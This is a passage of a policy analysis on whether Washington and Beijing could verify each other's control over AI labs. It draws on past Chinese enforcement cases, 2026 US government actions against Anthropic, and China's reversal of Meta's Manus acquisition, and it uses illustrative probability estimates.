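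The good impression lasted about three years. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and their clients, and said that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said that this violated China's promise of 2015. China had promised only not to "knowingly" support theft, so it could still say that it was unaware of what its contractors were doing. American prosecutors rejected that excuse in advance by naming the ministry, and treated the thefts as a decision by the Chinese state rather than a failure to restrain criminals.

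### China's control of fentanyl in 2019

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and for several years Chinese sellers mailed much of the supply directly to buyers in the United States. Chinese law banned particular versions of the drug one at a time, so a chemist could stay within the law by altering the molecule slightly. Xi agreed to close this gap at a dinner with President Trump in Buenos Aires in December 2018. From 1 May 2019, China controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class.

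The rule gave the police more power, but a rival still had to see whether they would use it. In November 2019 a court in the Chinese city of Xingtai sentenced nine people for selling fentanyl to American customers, one to a suspended death sentence and two to life in prison. The inquiry had begun in 2017 with a tip from American investigators, and an American official joined Chinese officials in presenting the result to the press. Washington could compare the verdict with what it already knew about the case, which it could not do with the secret arrests of 2015. But the police had broken up the group before the new rule existed, and fentanyl itself was already illegal, so the trial showed that China would cooperate against a known gang more than that it would enforce the rule.

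Neither step required much sacrifice. The sellers were small operators with no political influence, and Beijing made the promise when it wanted American goodwill during a trade war. Controlling the larger chemical industry, which makes the ingredients for fentanyl along with many legal products, would have required a greater sacrifice.

Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell almost to nothing. A US congressional commission reported in 2022 that Mexico had become the dominant source, and that criminal groups there were making the drug largely from Chinese chemicals. American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising for several years, so Beijing's curb on direct shipments did little to reduce those deaths, which was what mattered most to Washington.

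American leaders gave Beijing only brief credit for its drug enforcement. Trump complained in August 2019 that Xi had not kept his word. In August 2022 China suspended its cooperation on drugs in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. It resumed cooperation only after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. The suspension showed Washington that Beijing would withdraw its help over an unrelated quarrel. It also made the earlier enforcement look like a favour Beijing could grant or refuse, rather than the settled policy that an agreement would need.

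In February 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, arguing in his executive order that a government with such extensive surveillance and policing could curb the trade and had chosen not to. This is close to what Kydd and Walter's account of peace talks would predict. Washington still believed in Beijing's power, so the continuing trade in ingredients looked deliberate. The order didn't account for the possibility that a state that can imprison one gang may still struggle to supervise thousands of chemical exporters.

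### China's missile-export rules of 2002

In the 1990s American officials repeatedly accused Chinese companies of selling missile technology to Pakistan and Iran. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish rules for exporters. It issued the rules in August 2002. They listed controlled items and required exporters to obtain licences. American officials had long asked China to publish such rules, and it did so two months before President Jiang Zemin visited President George W. Bush in Texas.

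Like any newly announced law, the rules were weak evidence until Beijing refused licences to profitable firms or prosecuted those that ignored them. Washington kept finding sales it considered violations, and in 2003 it imposed sanctions on NORINCO, a large state-owned arms manufacturer, over dealings with Iran. China applied in 2004 to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their limits on missile exports, but the members did not admit it, largely because of doubts about how well Beijing enforced its rules.

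The dealer Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, became the best-known example of the problem. The US Treasury placed sanctions on his company, LIMMT, in 2006 for supplying Iran's missile programme. Prosecutors in New York charged him in 2009. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged him with using a network of front companies to evade the sanctions, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. China's foreign ministry objected to the United States applying its own laws to Chinese citizens.

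A sale by NORINCO should have affected American estimates differently from a sale by Li. The Chinese state owned NORINCO, so its conduct suggested that Beijing either approved of the sales or would not discipline one of its own firms. Li was a private broker who could change his company's name and move his stock, and an honest government might have lost track of him for a while. That excuse grew weaker as American officials publicly named him and his companies year after year. By 2014 Washington had given Beijing the kind of information that led to arrests in the hacking case, but had seen no comparable result. Beijing might still have lacked evidence that would hold up in a Chinese court, or been unwilling to act on American accusations. In either case, a foreign government planning an agreement could not have relied on the 2002 rules.

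### American chemical companies and foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals. American companies therefore had to admit foreign inspectors, some from rival countries. The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

The chemical companies had few objections to the treaty. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had advised the negotiators and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the association estimated that American firms could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Inspections threatened the companies' trade secrets and took up their employees' time, but exclusion would have hurt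 them more. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the US government could have forced an unwilling industry to comply.

The government caused the difficulties. Congress did not pass the law required for inspections until October 1998, and the Commerce Department took more than a year after that to issue detailed rules. Inspectors first entered an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Meanwhile, other members complained that their own companies were being inspected while American ones were not. Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and prohibited inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country. Arms-control specialists warned that other governments would copy these exemptions.

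Foreign governments had reason to conclude that American firms would comply once the law required it, and that Congress might delay or dilute what a president had signed. The treaty let them keep checking whether firms were complying. Inspections of American plants have continued since 2000 under an act of Congress, through several changes of president, whereas the effects of China's arrests and drug cooperation depended on its relations with Washington. The inspectors report to an international organisation, so a suspicious government does not have to rely on American assurances.

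### Why some of these efforts persuaded more than others

American officials revised their views most when they could measure results for themselves. Private security companies counted break-ins on their customers' networks, and customs officers seized drug parcels at American borders. Beijing could not easily alter either set of figures. The missile-export rules produced no such figures, because officials could not count sales that stayed hidden, and every sale they discovered was a failure of enforcement. A secret AI training run would also go uncounted unless inspectors or some technical means could reveal it.

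Counting a banned activity can mislead if people can switch to a substitute. Detected break-ins fell while hackers moved to other countries, and parcels of fentanyl disappeared while shipments of its ingredients continued. Both declines were real, but an observer who watched only one measure would have overestimated what Beijing had achieved. A lab ordered not to release a model could likewise keep using it internally, and its release record would still show full compliance.

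US pressure also made China's actions harder to interpret. Beijing arrested the hackers under threat of sanctions and tightened its drug laws during a trade war. An observer could reasonably infer that China would act when the United States applied enough pressure. It remained unclear whether China would act in a calmer year or after relations had broken down. The 2022 suspension was discouraging on this point, and an AI agreement might have to survive much worse disputes.

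None of the four cases involved a government forcing a large private company to give up something valuable against its will. The hackers and drug sellers were individuals or small groups, the American chemical companies consented, and Beijing took no visible action of this kind against NORINCO. Four cases are also too few to establish a rule, especially since the three Chinese ones all had the same audience. American officials had many other reasons to distrust Beijing in those years, and the experiments on reassurance suggest that some of them would have discounted almost anything it did.

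## What did Washington's actions against Anthropic show Beijing?

Washington tried twice in 2026 to make Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, act against its wishes. In February the Pentagon told the company to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and punished it when it refused. In June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users. In December news emerged that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying and codebreaking agency, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their research. Washington does not seem to have meant any of this as a message to Beijing about its control over AI firms, so it had little reason to stage any of it.

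### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits.

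On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the government or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

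At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. No American company had received the label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

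In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy called the announcement a legally dubious power play. She quoted a senior defence official who said, more than a week before the deadline, that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic suffered consequences for forcing its hand. She also noted that the military was using Claude in its war with Iran while calling the company a threat.

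The government's later conduct was even less consistent with the label. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it.

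Hegseth never carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. That law might have given the Pentagon Claude without the two limits, whereas the label only punished Anthropic for refusing to provide it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged the label based on section 3252, a procurement law, along with Trump's ban and the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction. The other label was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review it. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the label, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain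 Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. Anthropic therefore remained labelled a supply-chain risk despite the March injunction.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had penalized it without first giving it a hearing. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's whole case was a four-page memorandum. Its central claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, had failed because everyone now accepted that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

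The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law is broader and covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person's motives did not matter. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version for ever. They said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label.

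On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

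For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it cannot cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or forbid contractors to deal with it commercially. Neither ruling lets officials force a lab to do anything. Officials can refuse to buy, which puts heavy pressure on a lab that wants military contracts and much less on one that can do without them. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the courts the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic still did not accept the clause.

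### The order of 12 June

In the second week of June, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies it had chosen to fix weaknesses in important software. A researcher at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that might let criminals use Fable 5 for hacking. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration.

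Officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, one of them told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

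Anthropic had hours to respond, or a day at most. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* dates the shutdown to 12 June itself, and Chatham House to the day after. The letter did not require a general withdrawal, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, so American citizens could in theory have kept their access. But Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

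Transformer believes that officials knew the order would remove the models from the American market, and that they used export law to get the shutdown they had asked for and been refused. If so, the order did what they intended. If they meant to exclude only foreigners, the American shutdown was an accident, and the episode is weaker evidence that Washington can get the result it intends.

Export controls were an unusual legal tool for this purpose. The Commerce Department administers them under a 2018 act, mainly to govern things that leave the country. Fable 5 stayed on its servers, and users abroad could send it questions and receive answers. The department could also rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Reddie considers it unsettled whether the law covers using an AI model over the internet.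 Anthropic disputed the government's reasons and said that models already on sale had the same weakness, but it obeyed the order, which ended before any court could decide whether the law applied.

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a list of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without an export licence. He cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, Fortune (2026) reported. A second letter on 30 June, 18 days after the order, removed the licence requirement from both models. By then Anthropic had added protections against the jailbreak. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

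Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after that, because both the government and Anthropic had limited access to it. The government's limit ended on 30 June, as shown by the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which names both models. Anthropic's limit remained. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) noted that the company had offered Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners from the start. In early July, Anthropic was working with the government to admit more partners, including some from abroad. Officials may therefore have kept an informal say over who could use Mythos 5, though no order was in force.

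### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. A small team that coordinated with the agency was to do any further work, according to a summary on the news site Digg (December 2026), *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

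The two companies replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The labs were not defying the government by carrying on, because the NSA had made a request and not given an order. They may also have agreed to more in private than they announced, and restricting access to the findings already goes some way towards the small team that the agency wanted. But the request covered research inside the labs, unlike the June order, which covered finished products. If the government followed the request with an order, and the labs visibly stopped work they wanted to continue, Beijing would have much better evidence that Washington could enforce a halt on training.

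Beijing might not find that evidence comforting. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a Chinese official could easily suspect that it wanted the weaknesses for its own use. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026) raised a different objection to slowing the research, that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses, an American pause would protect nobody for long, and Washington would have less reason to insist on one.

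### What Chinese readers made of it

Chinese state media used the Pentagon dispute to attack the United States and promote China's proposals for governing AI. In *AI dispute reveals US hegemony* (Liu, 2026), a China Daily article, He Yun of Tsinghua University said that Washington might now treat any corporate behaviour that departed from its military or geopolitical goals as a "risk". Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences saw an increasingly assertive government and recommended an inclusive "Chinese solution". *AI Crossroads* (Wang, 2026), an opinion piece in Beijing Review, presented the dispute as political power overriding ethics.

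Both articles mentioned the injunction of 26 March, and China Daily put it near the top, but neither discussed what it implied about the American government's power over companies. Writers who want to tell a story about American hegemony have a motive to say little about the court, because that story depends on the American state being powerful.

Independent and commercial commentators were more varied. Much of what they wrote was gloating, because Anthropic had campaigned for tighter limits on chip sales to China and had accused three Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities in the same week that Hegseth threatened it. The Atlantic Council reported that one outlet saw "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". Gao Lingyun, a Chinese academic, complained that governments were defining national security arbitrarily to make companies serve their interests. The research firm Weijin quoted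 Dean Ball, an American critic of the Pentagon's decision, who wondered whether any technology company was safe in such a climate. ChinaTalk reported that many Chinese observers thought their country had settled years before who sets limits on military use, since no Chinese lab had ever pretended it could.

Some of this commentary overstated what the American government had achieved. Several writers cited Anthropic's February change to its safety policy as proof that the state always beats a company's ethics. The company had dropped its promise to pause training if its models reached certain danger thresholds. But Anthropic announced that change itself, in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's clause. The writers were also mostly asking whether one company could refuse its government, whereas an agreement with China would depend on whether Washington could make every lab comply.

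The best source of evidence for changed policy is a Bloomberg report, which The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarised ahead of President Xi Jinping's planned September visit to the United States. According to the report, Chinese officials privately feared that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon, and resented that Anthropic denied China even ordinary use of it. They were drafting responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctioning American AI firms and adding them to a list of restricted companies. Anthropic does no business in China, so such a penalty would have done it little harm.

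These officials were worried about the model and who could use it. Nothing in the report suggests that they had changed their estimate of Washington's control over its labs. If the June order affected them, it may have increased their alarm. The order cut off every foreigner overnight, while Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House. To Beijing, a government that can block foreigners and get that kind of help looks well placed to turn a private lab's work into a weapon.

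Beijing's own talks about restricting Chinese models are another possible sign that the order changed policy, but a weak one. They would be convincing evidence that Beijing copied the American step if officials had begun them only after 12 June and had cited the order, or had drafted rules that sorted users by nationality in the same way. Timing alone would prove little, because China had other reasons to think about access to AI that summer. After the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that stole American intellectual property. The countermeasures Bloomberg described would have hit American companies, and only if Washington moved first, so they look like preparations to retaliate rather than imitation.

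There is therefore no proof that Beijing copied the order. Copying it would show that Chinese officials thought restricting access was a useful policy, but they could still doubt that Washington would hold OpenAI or Google to a treaty.

### The three episodes under the five tests

| Test | Supply-chain label | June order | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the firm resist? | Yes, and it never accepted the clause | It refused to pause, then obeyed the order | The labs announced no pause |
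| Did the government pay a price? | Some, because the military had to replace software it was using | Some, because American users and allies lost access | None so far |
| Can a rival check the event? | Yes, through court records | Yes, because the models disappeared | Only in part |
| Did it reach frontier development? | No | Only through the ban on foreign employees | It would if the labs stopped |
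| Will the power last? | One court upheld it, and a petition for rehearing is pending | Unclear, because nobody has tested the law | There was no order |

The label was much the harsher of the two treatments, yet it may be evidence against control. Anthropic resisted strongly, and the government punished it severely but did not get its way. Suppose a government that controls its labs has a 20 per cent chance of ending up in that position, because it would usually win, and one without control has a 30 per cent chance. A rival that initially saw a 40 per cent chance of government control should then lower its estimate to 31 per cent. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

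That calculation assumes the government really wanted the clause. If Hegseth mainly wanted to frighten other contractors, the label may have worked. Lin concluded that the government had set out to make a public example of Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's exclusion. But OpenAI said its contract protected similar limits, so it is hard to tell how much it gave up out of fear.

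The June order is far better evidence. Officials had asked for a pause, the company had refused, and a day later the models were unavailable. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so Beijing could confirm its removal without spies or leaked documents. The earlier example of a halted release assumed that a government without control had a 3 per cent chance of halting one. The figure should be higher here, say 6 per cent, because Anthropic was already fighting the government in court and had good reason to avoid a second dispute. If the chance for a government with control is still 30 per cent, the estimated probability that Washington controls releases would rise from 40 to 77 per cent.

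Washington's actions gave Beijing less evidence that it could control training. Chatham House observes that blocking a model around the time of its release does not slow the development of the next one. If a government that could not stop a training run still had, say, a 20 per cent chance of forcing a product off the market, Beijing's estimate of Washington's power over training would rise only from 40 to 50 per cent.

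The order also barred foreign employees, which complicates this because it affected work inside the lab. Froman noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals. A longer ban might have slowed Anthropic's research considerably. But this would have been a clumsy way to enforce a halt, since a lab could carry on with American staff, and labs with few foreign employees would hardly be affected.

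How much the order hurt Washington is also debatable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded by warning against relying on a single AI supplier, and a French presidential candidate said that a country that depended on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. This was embarrassing for an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI. But in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the analyst Anton Leicht said that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to give the administration second thoughts. If officials agreed, they risked little, and Beijing learned little about whether they would accept the much larger losses from a halt on training.

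### Strong control or improvisation?

Froman argues most clearly that the June order proved government control. He says that the government showed both the "willingness and capacity" to deny foreigners a leading American model, and that it established that officials, not companies, would decide when a model was too dangerous. Transformer went further, describing the result as a licensing regime in which a lab needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

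Others thought the government was improvising its policy. Ten days before the June order, Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* called the June order an improvisation. It quoted Dean Ball, who was baffled that an administration that had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China would cut close allies off from Mythos. Chatham House thought the approach was volatile. Although Transformer wrote of a licensing regime, it agreed that the decision was arbitrary, since officials had acted on a tip from Amazon and had no agreed standard for what made a model too dangerous. The White House replied that it was working with the industry to balance innovation against national security.

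Washington's actions suggest that it has control over Anthropic, even if they were improvised. A government that can remove a product used around the world by sending a single letter, without a plan or a purpose-built law, evidently has a great deal of practical power over the company that sells it. The improvisation casts more doubt on whether Washington would keep using that power. Beijing would want to know that Washington would still be enforcing an agreement in five years, and the administration dropped the June order in under three weeks. It may have done so for the sensible reason that Anthropic had fixed the problem, but a foreign government could not tell this apart from a loss of interest because officials had never published the conditions for lifting the ban.

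Weak legal footing matters for a similar reason. Even if the courts accepted everything Washington did in June, export law could not stop an American team from training a model on American servers. The method also would not work on a lab that had published its model for anyone to download, because Washington could not recall the copies with a letter.

The most serious objection is that the order may have come from personal conflict. Froman listed three competing explanations for it: the jailbreak, a report that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and the quarrel that began with the Pentagon. Lin found unlawful retaliation in the February and March measures. She did not rule on the June order, but her judgment would give a foreign observer reason to wonder whether it was retaliation too. If officials acted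 because they disliked Anthropic, the episode is evidence about only one lab, whereas an agreement would also have to bind labs that the administration likes.

OpenAI is the closest comparison. In late June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted partners, reportedly at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This suggests that officials were worried about dangerous models in general and not just acting on a grudge against Anthropic. OpenAI may have expected an order if it refused, since Anthropic had just lost two products overnight. But it might have agreed anyway, because it gave up only a few weeks of wider sales and kept the goodwill of the government, an important customer. Because OpenAI did not resist, Beijing still cannot tell whether Washington would force a halt on a company it was on good terms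 with.

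## What do Beijing's penalties on its technology firms show Washington?

Beijing has a longer record than Washington of making technology companies act against their wishes. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale and fined two companies a total of about $4 billion. In 2026 it made Meta, the American owner of Facebook, undo its purchase of an AI start-up with Chinese founders. This record leaves little doubt that Beijing can punish a company or break up a deal, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing could stop a lab from training a model.

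### Ant, Alibaba and DiDi

Ant Group, a payments company controlled by the billionaire Jack Ma, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion. In late October Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese regulators of stifling innovation. Officials summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, the e-commerce company that Ma had co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the fine. The ride-hailing company DiDi, by contrast, sold shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator had urged it to wait. Within days the regulator opened an investigation and made app stores remove DiDi's app. DiDi left the New York exchange a year later, and in July 2022 the regulator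 fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws.

The campaign cost China's technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value and made investors wary of the whole sector. Officials later changed course, and in February 2025 President Xi held a friendly meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. An American official might conclude that Beijing had kept its powers over companies but become more reluctant to use them.

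Beijing could also easily enforce its decisions. A stock exchange could stop Ant's listing, and app stores could remove DiDi. Catching a lab that was secretly training a forbidden model would be harder, because officials would have to find out what was happening inside a data centre.

### The Manus case

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. When it launched in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm O'Melveny. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Other Chinese technology firms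 have made similar moves while keeping operations in China, a practice known as "Singapore-washing".

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. It did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report of more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon began to investigate the deal. Meta maintained that it "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In March the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving mainland China. That report comes from WireByte, a news site that uses AI to help produce its articles, so it deserves some caution.

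On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. It came from the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks under rules dating from 2021, and the law firm O'Melveny notes that nobody had used those rules to reverse a completed deal before. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which O'Melveny thinks was meant to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore one. Competition law would have required a longer review and a published explanation.

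Meta and Manus did undo the deal, but it took more than three months. Meta separated its operations from Manus and stopped sharing data with it, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again and would delete some users' data from the months under Meta to satisfy regulators. A person close to the company told reporters that Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, all earlier shareholders, had bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that by 8 October Manus was operating independently and had raised more than $500 million.

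The reversal did not undo all of the deal's effects. Benchmark, a Californian venture firm and early investor, was not among the reported buyers. It had already received its share of Meta's money, according to *Meta moves to unwind $2B Manus deal after Beijing's demand*. In August Manus was still storing its data in the United States and Singapore, although it had reportedly considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Meta had also owned the company for seven months, and Beijing could not take back what Meta's engineers had learned in that time.

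Manus is better evidence of Beijing's control over companies than the fines on Alibaba and DiDi, because the start-up had taken expensive steps to leave China and still could not escape Beijing's reach. Meta seems to have lost out too, since it got back only about what it had paid, although Manus's annualised revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million to $500 million since the purchase. Washington can check much of this without trusting Beijing, because Meta is an American company and can tell officials what happened.

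However, Beijing had unusual leverage in this case. Meta earns roughly a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China, so it had a lot to lose from a long dispute. If the travel bans were real, Beijing also had power over the founders. It would have less leverage over a company whose leaders and customers were all abroad.

The case is also weak evidence about whether Beijing controls frontier development. Manus does not train leading models, and its product relies on Western companies' language models. In a made-up example, Washington thinks it 40 per cent likely that Beijing can decide who owns a Chinese AI company, and also 40 per cent likely that it can stop a lab from training. A government with either power has a 40 per cent chance of reversing such a deal. If a government without power over ownership has a 5 per cent chance, the reversal should raise Washington's first estimate to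 84 per cent. A government that cannot stop training might still have a 25 per cent chance, so the second estimate should rise only to 52 per cent. In practice, it is also much easier to find out who owns a company than what its computers are doing.

Beijing could still get the acquisition reversed after Manus had moved abroad and Meta had paid for it. But if a lab finished a forbidden training run before anyone noticed, officials could punish its managers and seize its computers, yet copies of the model might already exist elsewhere.

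### Money, people and models

During 2026 Beijing also tightened its control over investment, staff and foreign access to Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that the Manus order came amid growing scrutiny of American investment in Chinese AI start-ups, and firms working on advanced AI reportedly need approval before they accept American money. This gives officials more influence over a lab that needs cash, since it has fewer investors to choose from, but it would put little pressure on a lab that can fund itself.

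Top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). To enforce this rule, officials must know who the important researchers are, and that knowledge would help them supervise a halt on training. But the policy would also suit a government that wanted to win the AI race, because it keeps skilled people and their ideas at home.

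Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry led talks in June and July with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The research firm said Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it, and it inferred that Beijing wanted powers like those Washington was using. China's filing system already covered public AI services at home, but it had a different purpose. Officials also considered stopping foreigners from downloading the best models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model independently, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Nothing had been decided as of 22 July, according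 to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

On 16 October, the ministry published a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. The prohibited ones would include AI systems that generate malicious code, and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) says the ministry could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's account of how the rules would apply to a restricted model.

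| How a company offers the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online, through a website, an app or a connection for other software | No export licence |
| In a small version that runs on a user's own device | No export licence |
| As open weights that anyone can download | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |

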